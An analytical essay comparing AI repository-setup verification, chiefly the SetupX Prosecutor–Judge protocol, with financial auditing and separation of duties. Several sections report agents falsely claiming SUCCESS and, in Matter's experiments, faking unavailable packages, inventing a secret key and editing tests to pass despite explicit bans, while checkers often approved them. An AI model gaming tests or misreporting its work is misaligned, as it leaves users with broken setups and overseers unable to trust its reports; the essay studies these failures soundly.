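# Separating evidence collection from final judgment: AI setup verification compared with financial auditing

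## What a setup check must establish, and two meanings of separation

A software repository holds a project's source code, which seldom runs as downloaded. Repository setup means installing what the project needs, such as other packages, compilers and system libraries, until its documented commands and tests run. Developers have long done this by hand. AI agents, which are language models that issue commands on a computer and read the results, now do some of it. An agent usually finishes by reporting that the setup succeeded, and someone then has to decide whether to accept that report.

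Financial auditors have had a version of this problem for much longer. A company prepares its accounts and vouches for them, and an outsider judges whether they are credible. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a setup check much like an audit with divided roles, in which a Prosecutor agent collects evidence that the setup is faulty and a Judge agent decides whether the evidence holds. Accountants also divide their checking work, but in more than one way and for different reasons.

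### A package that installs and does not run

The Python library awxkit supplies `awx`, a command-line client for the automation tool AWX. The library's README, included in openSUSE's *File awx-24.6.1.obscpio of Package python-awx-cli*, gives `pip install awxkit` as the installation command. In a bug report to AWX (2026), a user wrote on 30 March 2026 that awxkit installed under Python 3.12 but `awx` crashed on startup because Python could not find the module `pkg_resources`. The installer pip returns exit code 0, the standard code for a program that finished without error, when an installation completes, so a script that checked only the exit code would have recorded a success.

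The missing module used to come with setuptools, a common packaging tool. Setuptools' *History* (2026) dates the module's removal to version 82.0.0, on 8 February 2026. The user found that installing an older version in the environment seemed to fix the crash. Red Hat's *Configuring the awx CLI to Work with Ansible Automation Platform 2.5* shows the same error from Red Hat's own package of `awx`, so the problem was not limited to one machine.

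Whose fault is the crash? Zhou and colleagues need an answer, because their definition of a good setup turns on it. They call an environment $E$ valid for a repository $R$ when

$$\text{Valid}(E,R) \iff E \in D \ \wedge\ \forall f \in F_R:\ \text{Run}(f,E) \notin C_{\text{fail}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of container images (packaged, isolated copies of a system) that others can reproduce, and $F_R$ is everything the repository declares that a user can run, including its tests and documented commands. $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the set of setup-induced failures, which come from how someone installed the project. The usual causes are clashing dependencies, a missing build tool, an incomplete installation, or a mismatch in how the installer verified the result. Bugs in the project's own code or tests do not count as setup-induced failures.

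The `awx` crash is a borderline case between a project bug and a setup-induced failure. The maintainers' tracker labels it a bug, and the code did rely on a module that setuptools had marked for removal. But an installer could have avoided the crash by choosing an older setuptools, without changing the project's code, and on that reading it is a dependency clash and therefore setup-induced. A checker has to make this kind of attribution repeatedly, and two competent checkers could disagree.

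A checker commits a false pass when it approves a faulty setup, as the exit-code script would have done with `awx`, and raises a false alarm when it rejects a sound one, for instance because of a test that would fail on any machine. It is easy to avoid either error by allowing more of the other. *Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a widely cited setup agent, counts a setup as successful if the tests can run at all, whether they pass or fail, on the grounds that test outcomes vary within a repository anyway. This rule protects sound setups of buggy projects, but it also lets through any installation fault that turns a passing test into a failing one.

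### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 51 deployment tasks each. In each task, the agent received a paper, its code and a blank machine. After the agent finished, a hidden verifier ran a shortened version of an experiment from the paper. Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. In 102 of those failures, the agent chose to stop before reaching a time or step limit, and in 60 of the 102 it wrote SUCCESS in its closing report. Only 74 runs passed, so agents that chose to stop made at most 134 success reports, of which at least about 45% were false.

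The models date from the first half of 2026, so their pass rates are probably out of date, but how their reports went wrong is of more lasting interest. One task concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model efficiently. The agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, installed the method's own library, wrote a small test around a toy model, and declared success when the test passed. The paper's experiment crashed at once because the agent had never installed another package it needed, `huggingface_hub`. The agent need not have been dishonest, since the same mistaken idea of what the project required led it to omit the package and to write a test that could not reveal the omission. Laziness does not explain such failures either. In all 32 failures where an agent running one of the three strongest models chose to stop, it had first run a meaningful check on the project, but the check had the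 wrong target or was too weak.

An agent may make few false claims only because it makes few claims. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had four agents set up 44 machine-learning repositories and fill in a structured report, then compared the reports with the results of hidden probes. The probes contradicted 4 claims by an agent running GPT-5.1-Codex and between 16 and 20 by each of the other three. But the Codex agent often left uncertain fields empty, and its setups worked no more often than the others'.

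### What builds, imports and tests leave open

The obvious remedy is to ignore the agent's report and check something the agent does not write. Several such signals are in common use, and some exercise more of the project than others. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in three levels. An environment is installable if the build or installation commands finish, testable if test commands run, and runnable if the main program or an end-to-end workflow runs. According to the paper, the installable level provides no evidence that the program can run. The `awx` environment reached only this level for anyone who wanted to use the command.

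Import checks go a step deeper and come in two forms. A static check looks through the code for packages that seem to be missing, without running anything. A real import makes Python load the package. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) used static analysis to score Python repositories, and checked only compilation for projects that run on the Java virtual machine. When Zhou and colleagues applied both import checks to setups from EnvBench's tool, 90% of repositories passed the static check, but only 38% passed when the Prosecutor tried to import the dependencies inside the container.

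Even a real import can mislead, since a package may load while a part the code needs is missing. In one of the repositories that Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied, `import mmcv` succeeds although the package's compiled GPU routines, which the training code needs, are missing. An import check could well pass for `awx` too, because in the source that openSUSE distributes, the file that Python reads on `import awxkit` does not directly load the command-line module where the crash occurs.

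Test suites catch more, but they also have gaps. Li and colleagues point out that tests often replace real components with stand-ins, called mocks, or skip part of the path that a user's command would take. Some checks described as testing also don't run any tests. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that the script Repo2Run uses to decide whether an environment is ready only has the test framework collect the tests, which means loading the test files and listing their contents.

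Matter's experiments show a worse problem, in which agents cheat to make tests pass. He built small repositories whose tests needed a package that the agent could not legitimately obtain, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or altered the tests. In SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in its prompt. One agent noted that the rule forbade stand-ins, then described writing the fake package as "the expected environment setup". Repo2Run and SetupX both still marked most of the runs with cheating as successful. The samples are small and the situation is contrived, but a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also cheated in all 16 runs without countermeasures on a minimal agent that Matter wrote for comparison.

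These runs are also a problem for the formal definition. Read literally, the formula requires only that no declared target fail because of the setup, so a convincing fake can satisfy it by making the tests pass. To rule this out, a check must establish where the packages came from as well as whether the code runs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the success signals of three specialised tools with the verdicts of their own protocol and found gaps of 23 to 52 percentage points. These gaps measure disagreement, so they include any false alarms raised by the protocol. A human check gives cleaner evidence, and one exists for a different system. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), a separate Verify Agent inspects the test commands that the setup agent ran and approves the build if most tests pass, including those for core functions. People examined 100 approved setups and found two incomplete builds. This is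 a low rate of false passes, but a complete build is a less demanding standard than working documented commands. Nobody reported a similar check of the setups that the Verify Agent rejected, so the rate of false alarms, and therefore the total error, is unknown.

Part of the difficulty is that a fault is logically easier to prove than soundness. Li and colleagues treat a level as reached when one command at that level succeeds, while Zhou and colleagues require every declared target to run without a setup-induced failure. Under this stricter standard, a single crash is enough to fail a setup, and anyone can confirm it by running the command again. But nine working commands don't show that a tenth will work. Testing for soundness has no natural end, and a checker that tries only a sample of the commands accepts some risk of passing a faulty setup.

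### What an audit is, and where auditing separates people

Auditors openly accept the same risk. *AS 1000*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States, divides responsibility between a company's management and its auditor. Management prepares the financial statements, answers for them, and maintains internal control over financial reporting, the company's own procedures for keeping its records right. An outside firm, independent of the company in fact and in appearance, gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects". An error is material, roughly, if it is big enough to matter to an investor. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must either say so and give no opinion, or withdraw.

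The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. Audit risk is the remaining chance that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that are materially wrong. The equivalent for a setup check is the risk of a false pass. Audit risk does not include the opposite mistake, an unfavourable opinion on sound accounts.

The setup agent corresponds to management, the finished environment to the accounts, and whoever checks the environment to the auditor. The outside firm's independence corresponds to the rule that the agent that installed the environment should not certify it. The Prosecutor and the Judge, however, are both checkers, so the separation between them is an additional one within the checking side. Auditing has two possible counterparts to this separation, which people easily confuse because both use a second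 person as a check on the first.

Separation of duties is an internal control at the company being audited. It divides a task among employees so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the books cannot also approve payments to that supplier. Management designs the control, and it applies to ordinary transactions all year. The auditor may test whether it works but takes no part in it.

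The second reviewer belongs to the audit firm and reviews the audit itself. An engagement partner leads the audit, and another qualified auditor from outside the team, the engagement quality reviewer, must give approval before the firm releases its report. Unlike the company's own controls, which deal with theft by a clerk, this review guards against poor judgment by the partner, who may have misread the evidence, accepted too little of it or grown too comfortable with the client.

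The Prosecutor and the Judge are hard to match to roles in an audit firm. The PCAOB makes the engagement partner responsible both for supervising the team that gathers the evidence and for determining that the conclusions behind the opinion are appropriate and supported by enough evidence. The audit firm thus makes one person responsible for both evidence and judgment, then adds another judgment, whereas Zhou and colleagues separate evidence collection from judgment.

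A Prosecutor and a Judge share features with both controls. As with separation of duties, neither agent can reject a setup alone, because a guilty verdict requires a charge from the Prosecutor and confirmation from the Judge. As with the second reviewer, the Judge examines another checker's work and takes no part in the installation. Which control the pair more closely resembles, if either, depends on what each role may see and do, and above all on whether the Judge can look for faults that the Prosecutor never charged.

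## SetupX: a Prosecutor that files charges and a Judge that tests them

SetupX both installs a project and checks the installation. A setup agent works inside a Docker container, an isolated copy of a Linux system, where it runs commands, reads the output and decides what to try next. Zhou and colleagues gave this agent a store of advice from earlier installations and a stack of container snapshots, which let it undo a fix that makes things worse. The agent may not finish until it satisfies an In-Loop Verifier, another agent that runs the project's tests and reports whether any failures come from the installation or from the project itself. The Verifier may not install packages or change the project's files.

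The Prosecutor and the Judge start work after the setup agent declares the job finished. Zhou and colleagues added them because earlier checks had two gaps. An agent's assessment of its own installation is not independent. An external signal, such as a count of missing imports, is independent but gives only a pass or fail, so it does not show whether the installer or the project is at fault. SetupX bases each rejection on a charge, which consists of one specific alleged failure caused by the setup and the evidence for it.

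### What the Prosecutor does

The Prosecutor has full access to the container and works through six steps in a fixed order:

1. It identifies the project's language and build system from telltale files.
2. It reads the full record of what the setup agent did.
3. It imports the project's core dependencies, using the same Python interpreter that the setup agent configured.
4. It looks up the commands and example scripts in the README and launches a representative selection of them.
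5. It runs the test suite itself and compares the results.
6. It files charges, each backed by concrete evidence, under the rule "when in doubt, prosecute".

Choosing the right interpreter in the third step prevents a common mistake. A machine can hold several copies of Python with different packages, and a checker that used the wrong copy would report packages as missing even though the setup agent had installed them. The import check also gives the Prosecutor evidence when a project has few tests or none.

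Zhou and colleagues print excerpts from the prompts in an appendix, where the sequence of steps is slightly different. It has no separate step for reading the setup agent's record, and it ends by checking whether the Verifier's conclusion is credible. In the prompts, they also tell the Prosecutor to be sceptical and to rely on what it finds in the container, because the other two agents' reports could be wrong.

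The `awx` client installs without error and then crashes because `pkg_resources` is missing. The import check might well miss this, since `import awxkit` can succeed. The Prosecutor would find the crash in the fourth step if it launched `awx`. It would almost certainly do so if the project had a single main command, but large projects document many. If a README listed 20 commands and one was broken, a Prosecutor that tried five at random would find the broken one a quarter of the time. The formal definition of a valid environment covers every command the project declares, but the investigation tests only a sample of them.

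### What the Judge may and may not do

For each charge, the Judge runs one or two commands of its own to check the evidence. It dismisses the charge if the results contradict the evidence, if the problem concerns an optional dependency, or if something external caused the failure. If the Judge upholds at least one charge, the verdict is guilty. If it dismisses every charge, or the Prosecutor filed none, the setup passes.

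Suppose the Prosecutor charges that `awx` crashes because the installed setuptools no longer contains `pkg_resources`. The Judge can check the facts with two commands, starting `awx` to reproduce the crash and listing the installed version of setuptools to confirm the cause. It is harder to decide whether the setup is to blame. A Judge might treat a change made by the setuptools maintainers as an external factor and dismiss the charge. Zhou and colleagues seem to mean something narrower, since their example of a cause outside the setup is missing data from an external service. On that reading, the charge should stand. The Judge needs a clear rule to decide this, however many commands it runs.

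The Judge's ability to run commands is still an advantage over the courtroom-style schemes from which Zhou and colleagues adapted the roles. In those schemes, language models assess a piece of text, and a judge mostly weighs arguments. SetupX's Judge can check for itself whether a program crashes, but it does so in a container that the Prosecutor has already used, and anything the Prosecutor changed there could affect the result.

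The Judge rules only on the charges. Zhou and colleagues write in its prompt that "you do not conduct open-ended investigation", and the excerpt contains no procedure for adding a charge if the Judge finds another fault. The Judge also has no third verdict for cases where the evidence is insufficient to decide.

### How the Judge changes the error rates

Some simple arithmetic shows what this arrangement can and cannot achieve. Let $d$ be the chance that the Prosecutor files a true charge against a faulty setup, and $u$ the chance that the Judge upholds it. Let $c$ be the chance that a sound setup draws a charge, and $v$ the chance that the Judge wrongly upholds that one. If each setup draws at most one charge, then

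$$P(\text{false pass}) = 1 - du \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = cv$$

Without a Judge, every charge would lead to a rejection, so the rate of false passes would be $1-d$ and the rate of false alarms would be $c$. Since $u$ and $v$ are at most 1, adding a Judge cannot lower the first rate or raise the second.

Nobody has published these rates for SetupX, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the Prosecutor files a true charge against 80% of faulty setups, and the Judge upholds 95% of those charges. Suppose the Prosecutor also files a false charge against 30% of sound setups, and the Judge upholds 20% of those. The last two rows of the table assume that half of all setups are faulty.

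| Illustrative rate | Prosecutor alone | Prosecutor and Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty setups that pass | 20% | 24% |
| Sound setups that fail | 30% | 6% |
| Share of passes that are faulty | 22% | 20% |
| Share of rejections that are sound | 27% | 7% |

The Judge lets through a few more faulty setups, but it also clears many sound ones that would otherwise have failed. A pass becomes slightly more trustworthy because the passes now include more sound setups. Even a Judge that upheld every true charge and dismissed every false one would leave false passes at 20%, because it would not review faults that the Prosecutor missed.

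Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each error does. If half of the setups are faulty, the Judge reduces the total harm as long as a false pass is less than six times as harmful as a false alarm. If only a fifth are faulty, the limit rises to 24 times. A false alarm does little harm to a developer who can rerun a rejected installation, so the Judge may not be worth using. A Judge makes more sense when someone uses the verdicts to compare tools, as Zhou and colleagues do, because wrongly rejected setups distort the comparison just as wrongly approved ones do.

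The arithmetic also explains the rule about prosecuting in doubt, which raises both $d$ and $c$. That would be a poor policy for a checker working alone, but the Judge will dismiss most of the extra false charges if it is good at recognising them. Doctors do something similar when they screen with a sensitive test and confirm with a more specific one.

The pair is better compared with a single agent told to weigh the evidence evenly than with a Prosecutor alone, because nobody would tell a lone checker to reject a setup on every doubt. If such an agent caught 70% of faulty setups and rejected 6% of sound ones, the pair in the table would be better, with 24% false passes against 30%. If the agent caught 80% at the same rate of false alarms, it would beat the pair and cost less to run. Only an experiment can show which case is closer to the truth.

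Several charges against one setup complicate matters, since a single upheld charge is fatal. If the Judge upholds each of $n$ false charges independently with probability $v$, it rejects a sound setup with probability

$$1-(1-v)^n$$

With $v = 0.1$, a sound setup is rejected 27% of the time if it faces three false charges and 65% of the time if it faces ten. Large projects have more dependencies and commands to object to, so they face a higher risk of wrongful rejection. True charges add up in the same way, so a faulty setup facing two of them, each with a 95% chance of success, is caught 99.75% of the time. These figures assume that charges succeed independently, which is unlikely in practice. If one misunderstanding led the Judge to accept all three false charges or none, the risk of wrongful rejection would be 10%.

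### The benchmark results

Zhou and colleagues evaluated SetupX on 100 of the 329 Python repositories in *EnvBench*. They kept the repositories with detectable tests, had an agent attempt the installations to sort them by difficulty, and selected 44 easy, 37 medium and 19 hard ones. They compared SetupX, with and without its store of advice, against three general coding agents (Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenCode) and three specialised setup tools (ExecutionAgent, Repo2Run and the tool from EnvBench). Each of the eight systems had an hour per run in a fresh container. The Prosecutor and Judge then examined the results of all eight, and a run that timed out counted as a failure.

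SetupX passed on 92 repositories with its advice and on 82 without. Claude Code passed on 73, ExecutionAgent on 59, and the other two specialised tools on between 38 and 45. SetupX with advice passed on 79% of the hard repositories and Claude Code on 63%. Every system in this experiment ran on Qwen3.5 Plus, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so Claude Code's score is weak evidence of how it performs with a Claude model.

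SetupX's lead over Claude Code is too large for the choice of repositories to explain. If the 100 repositories were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 96% for SetupX and from about 64% to 81% for Claude Code. Chance variation between runs on the same repository is harder to rule out, because Zhou and colleagues base their comparison on single runs. Li and colleagues ran their own agent, HerAgent, three times on each repository, and on one benchmark its results varied between runs for 24 of the 54 repositories. On another benchmark, with 40 repositories, its success rate was 75% in two rounds and 90% in the third. The SetupX results contain similar oddities, such as a failure on the repository `trax` with its advice and a pass without it.

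Success rates based on the same verdicts differ by 23 to 52 percentage points from those based on the specialised tools' own success signals. Those signals were a built container image, an install command that returned 0, or a normal exit by the program running the setup. Zhou and colleagues attribute the EnvBench tool's drop from 90% to 38% to the Prosecutor's import test. But this 52-point drop matches the largest gap in their comparison with full verdicts, so the lower figure may reflect the entire protocol, including failed commands and tests. Their table of individual results also marks missing evaluation data as a failure, without giving the number of such cases.

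Mistakes by the Prosecutor and the Judge would not necessarily upset the ranking. If a share $s$ of a system's setups is sound, and the protocol has false alarm rate $a$ and false pass rate $m$, the observed pass rate is

$$q = (1-a)s + m(1-s)$$

With the illustrative error rates of 6% and 24%, an observed 92% corresponds to about 97% sound setups, and an observed 73% corresponds to about 70%. The real difference would then be 27 points instead of 19. A checker that errs equally often on every system's work makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. The ranking could be wrong only if the protocol treats some systems more leniently than others.

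### No outside standard for the verdicts

Every pass rate on the 100 repositories depends on the accuracy of the Prosecutor and the Judge. Zhou and colleagues defend the protocol by citing the gap between its verdicts and the tools' own claims, but false alarms would also widen that gap. Neither the paper nor the project's README describes a comparison of the verdicts with human labels.

The paper also reports no experiment that removes either the Prosecutor or the Judge. In the ablations, which remove or replace parts of the system, Zhou and colleagues changed only the store of advice and the model. They switched the store off, changed how SetupX selects entries, mixed 1,770 artificial entries into the 600 real ones, and replaced Qwen3.5 Plus with Claude Opus 4.6. The Prosecutor and the Judge gave the verdicts throughout. The paper doesn't give the number of charges or the share that the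 Judge dismissed, which would be the easiest evidence to collect from existing logs. If the Judge dismissed almost nothing, a Prosecutor alone would have produced nearly the same results.

Other researchers have checked their judge against an outside standard. In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare their judge's decisions with human labels on 460 recorded runs. The judge is a single language model that reads the record of a setup and approves it if the tests ran to completion, even if some failed. That is easier to judge than what SetupX asks of its Judge, but the comparison shows that a research team can collect a few hundred human labels.

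Li and colleagues compare HerAgent's own checks with a benchmark's success commands. With the full HerAgent, 96.3% of setups passed its own checks when rerun in a clean container and 90.7% also passed the benchmark's, a difference of three out of 54 repositories. With a weakened version that cut the installation script into arbitrary pieces, the figures were 68.5% and 48.1%, a difference of 11 repositories. So a checker's accuracy on one system's output doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another's.

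Relying on one model adds to the uncertainty. Qwen3.5 Plus installed the projects, prosecuted and judged, and if it does not know that a project needs a certain package, it may omit the package as setup agent and then fail to look for it as Prosecutor. SetupX again passed on 92 repositories when run with Claude Opus 4.6, at more than ten times the cost, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the design of the system matters more here than the strength of the model. This result does not settle the matter, because they leave it unclear whether Opus also took over as Prosecutor and Judge. The unchanged score could also partly reflect repositories that are impossible to install under the benchmark's rules, or that the protocol wrongly rejects whatever the setup agent does. Neither explanation can cover all eight of SetupX's original failures, since Claude Code passed on two of them, `trax` and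 `neuralforecast`. But `django-lfs` and `staged-recipes` failed with every system, which fits either explanation, and a person could probably find out which is right in an afternoon.

Three human raters judged a part of SetupX's work that the Prosecutor and the Judge did not examine. This part consisted of 22 larger tasks, each involving several connected repositories. The raters inspected the containers, checking, for instance, whether the main package could be imported and its tests collected, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They rated SetupX's result as complete in 6 cases and mostly complete in 11, while Qwen Code had 1 complete and 16 mostly complete. In one task, which involved a client library for the database TerminusDB, SetupX started a database server and ran the integration tests against it, and 122 passed. Qwen Code also started the server, but stopped after listing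 the tests.

Zhou and colleagues explain in the README that SetupX skips the Prosecutor and the Judge for tasks of this kind. In the paper, they argue that no single protocol covers a system spread over several containers and services. That is a fair reason to use human raters, but it means that no setup has both a human rating and a verdict from the protocol. If the containers still exist, people could rate setups that the protocol has already judged, without new runs. If they examined all 92 of SetupX's passes and found no faults, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of such passes are faulty. Checking the 27 Claude Code setups that did not pass would give a first estimate of false alarms.

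### Installations that could not succeed

Matter ran the closest thing to an independent test of SetupX. He gave it projects that no agent could legitimately install, so any approval was a false pass. Even after he made the projects more realistic, SetupX's setup agent produced passing tests in 15 of 16 runs without countermeasures.

He also altered four repositories from the SetupX benchmark. In three of them he removed a publicly available component, and the agent restored it correctly. In the fourth, `nonebot2`, he added a test that needed a secret key that was not in the repository. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then made one up, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the test's expected signature to match.

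Matter reports that SetupX mostly counted the runs with fake packages as successes, but he gives no separate figures for the Prosecutor and the Judge. It is therefore unknown how often the Prosecutor failed to object and how often the Judge dismissed an objection. The data should be easy to obtain, because SetupX's result file stores the outcomes of the setup phase and the later review in separate fields.

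The design of the investigation probably explains this. A good fake package can be imported, the documented commands start, and the tests pass, so the third, fourth and fifth steps find no problem. Only the record of the setup agent's actions shows that the agent wrote the package itself, and the published prompt excerpt has no separate step for reading that record. If the Prosecutor did charge the agent with faking a package, the Judge could confirm the facts by trying to download the genuine one. But the Judge might still dismiss the charge, because in SetupX a setup-induced failure means that something fails to run, and here everything runs.

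A change to the setup agent did stop the cheating. Matter explicitly banned stand-ins and gave the agent an action for reporting an impossible setup and ending the run. When he added this action to SetupX's usual text format, the agent still faked a result in 7 of 16 runs. When he presented all actions through the model's built-in tool-calling format, it faked none and reported the problem in all 16. It also still installed a comparison project that had a legitimate solution. He tested only one model and two impossible projects, so the result may not carry over to other cases. Still, the change reduces the number of faulty setups that reach the Prosecutor, which a Judge cannot do.

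### How charges become advice for later setups

After the verdict, an agent called the Distiller reads the setup record, the charges and the verdict, and turns problems and their solutions into new entries for the store of advice. Each entry contains the error messages that should trigger it, an explanation, commands to run, and counts of how often the advice has helped. One entry, for projects that manage their dependencies with a tool called Poetry, advises the agent to resolve version conflicts within Poetry instead of installing packages by hand. Its counters show 63 uses, with 37 successes and 15 failures.

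Zhou and colleagues tell the Distiller to start with the charges, which they describe in its prompt as "the cleanest causal knowledge source." Even a setup that the Judge found guilty can supply lessons. When a later installation runs into trouble, another agent searches the store for similar situations and passes on up to three entries, preferring advice that has worked before. A fault that the Prosecutor finds in one project can therefore help the setup agent avoid the same fault in the next.

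The store also gives the setup agent indirect knowledge of the Prosecutor. Over time, charges will add advice about the kinds of fault the Prosecutor notices but none about the kinds it overlooks, so an agent that follows the advice should improve fastest on the points the Prosecutor checks. If the Judge upholds a false charge, that could also leave a false lesson in the store.

Before the evaluation, Zhou and colleagues removed all entries that came from the 100 test repositories, so the setup agent could not look up the solution to a test case. But the remaining entries come from projects in the same collection, and none of the competing systems had access to them. The protocol could therefore give SetupX an advantage.

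Most of the improvement from 82 to 92 passes is probably real, though a few of the ten points could come from setups that have merely become better at satisfying this Prosecutor. With the illustrative error rates from before, 82 passes would correspond to about 83 sound setups and 17 faulty ones, 4 of which the protocol would wrongly approve. If the advice made no additional setups sound, the protocol would have to approve 14 of the 17 faulty ones to reach 92 passes. That would be a very large shift, and advice such as the Poetry entry describes a real repair.

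The version without advice avoids that problem, and it still beat Claude Code by nine points. But its setup agent could consult the In-Loop Verifier and make repairs while it worked. According to the README for Zhou and colleagues' benchmark code, the Verifier is run on the general coding agents' work only after they have finished. The Verifier runs the tests and separates setup faults from project faults much as the Prosecutor does, so SetupX can check its work against something close to the final test before it is judged. This is a good feature for users, since the repairs are real, but it makes the nine points harder to interpret as a measure of general skill.

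The counters attached to each entry are a smaller concern. According to the README, the published store contains the values they accumulated during the experiments. If SetupX kept updating them during the benchmark, its work on earlier test repositories affected which advice it ranked highest for later ones, even though no entry came from a test repository. Resetting the counters before each run would remove this doubt. Finding out whether the advice produces sound setups or only acceptable ones would require examining the containers from both versions of SetupX with a checker whose charges never entered the store.

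## Separation of duties in a company's payments

SetupX rejects an installation only when two agents find fault with it. Separation of duties similarly requires at least two employees to take part in any company payment. This works well against an employee acting alone but poorly when employees collude, and economists have studied what it would take to prevent collusion.

### One invoice and four duties

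Suppose a manufacturer receives a $50,000 invoice for pumps. The purchasing manager confirms that the company ordered and received the pumps, then approves the invoice (authorisation). The treasurer, who has control over the money in the bank account (custody), sends the payment. A bookkeeper enters the invoice and the payment in the ledger (recording). At the end of the month, a fourth employee compares the ledger with the bank's and the supplier's statements and asks about anything that does not match (reconciliation). Reconciliation depends on these outside documents, which neither the treasurer nor the bookkeeper can rewrite.

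Joining any two of these duties makes some fraud possible:

| Duties held by one employee | What that employee could do |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and custody | Approve an invoice from an invented supplier and pay it into their own account |
| Authorisation and recording | Enter an invented supplier in the books and approve its invoice, which the treasurer then pays in good faith |
| Authorisation and reconciliation | Approve an inflated invoice, then explain away the questions it raises |
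| Custody and recording | Take the $50,000 and enter it as a payment to the real supplier |
| Custody and reconciliation | Take money without any entry in the ledger and hide the gap between ledger and bank statement |
| Recording and reconciliation | Enter the genuine invoice a second time with new bank details, then mark both payments as matched |

Separating these duties also catches honest mistakes. If the treasurer types the wrong account number, the supplier's statement will show an unpaid invoice, and the employee who reconciles the accounts has no reason to ignore it.

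The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules on such controls for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. This edition replaced a 2014 version and applies from fiscal year 2026. In it, GAO tells managers to separate authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets, so that no single person controls every important part of a transaction. GAO also tells managers to keep "incompatible duties" apart. This rule is stricter, because an employee who held three of the four duties would still not control every part, and the table shows that even two can be too many.

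The stricter rule matches the one in *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, a widely used guide for companies. The guide comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of American accounting and auditing bodies. Both documents require an organisation that cannot separate incompatible duties to find another control. In a firm with three office staff, the owner might open the bank statements herself. COSO, like the PCAOB, refers only to reasonable assurance.

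The comparison with SetupX is imperfect because the two systems guard against different kinds of error. In a company, the dangerous act is making a payment, which requires several people to cooperate. In setup verification, the dangerous act is approving a faulty setup. SetupX allows this after a single lapse, because the setup passes if the Prosecutor overlooks the fault or the Judge dismisses the charge. A rejection requires both agents, so SetupX protects against wrongful rejections in the way a company protects against wrongful payments. The direct equivalent of the payment rule would be to require two agents to approve each setup separately. If each missed 20% of faulty setups and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both, though there would be more false alarms.

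### The rule in computer systems

When payments run through software, a company has to build separation of duties into its employees' access rights. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney explained how in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security was mostly about who could read secret data, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about who can change data, and how.

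Clark and Wilson proposed that users change important records only through approved programs, and that the system keep a list of which user may run which program on which records. Someone then checks that the list keeps duties separate, so that, for example, no user can both approve invoices and release payments. Their most basic rule is that a person who creates or certifies such a program may not run it on real data, because a programmer could otherwise write a payment program that also sent money to their own account, and then run it.

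Clark and Wilson use a purchase as their example. If one person can place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, that person can pay an invented company for goods that never arrive, and the books will still balance. A check of the books alone will not reveal the fraud, because the discrepancy is between the books and what is in the warehouse.

A fixed list of permissions is stricter than some companies need. In a small department, every clerk might be allowed to both enter and approve payments, as long as nobody approves a payment they entered. The system must then check who entered each payment as well as the clerk's job. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a rule of this kind from commercial practice. They also examined a widely used product that enforced separation of duty in financial transactions but did not satisfy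 Clark and Wilson's rules.

The Green Book extends the principle to the people who run the systems. GAO suggests separating the design, testing and introduction of new software, and separating transaction processing from database management. Access rights are harder to violate than instructions. A clerk without permission to release payments cannot release one, whereas in Matter's experiments SetupX's setup agent often faked a package even though its prompt told it not to.

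### What collusion does to the control

Separation of duties works because each employee can be expected to refuse to join a colleague's fraud or to report it. It no longer protects the company if employees agree to commit fraud together. A purchasing manager and a bookkeeper who cooperate can do everything that one person can do in the second row of the table. GAO acknowledges that separation can reduce the risk of managers overriding controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion".

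The records may not reveal the problem either. According to the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Fraud Awareness Spotlight*, an agency meets the requirement if it can document that at least two people took part in a transaction. A transaction would have that documentation even if the two people conspired, or if the second was honest but signed without looking.

The accomplice may also work outside the company. Suppose the pumps are worth $40,000, the purchasing manager agrees to pay $50,000, and the supplier secretly gives the manager $5,000 of the difference. The pumps arrive, the invoice matches the order, and different employees still perform each of the four duties. Dividing the work gives little protection here, because only the purchasing manager's job required knowing what the pumps were worth.

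The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. For 2,054 of them, it gives losses by the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Cases | Share | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
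|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,050 | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 373 | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 631 | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Almost half of the cases involved collusion, and the median loss with three or more perpetrators was nearly six times the median with one. Other employees were the most common partners, at 48%, but suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was higher when the partner was a supplier ($240,000) or a customer ($372,000) than when it was another employee ($200,000).

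ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show how much of the difference getting around controls explains. Owners and executives also steal far more than ordinary employees, so if they more often have accomplices, their position accounts for some of the difference.

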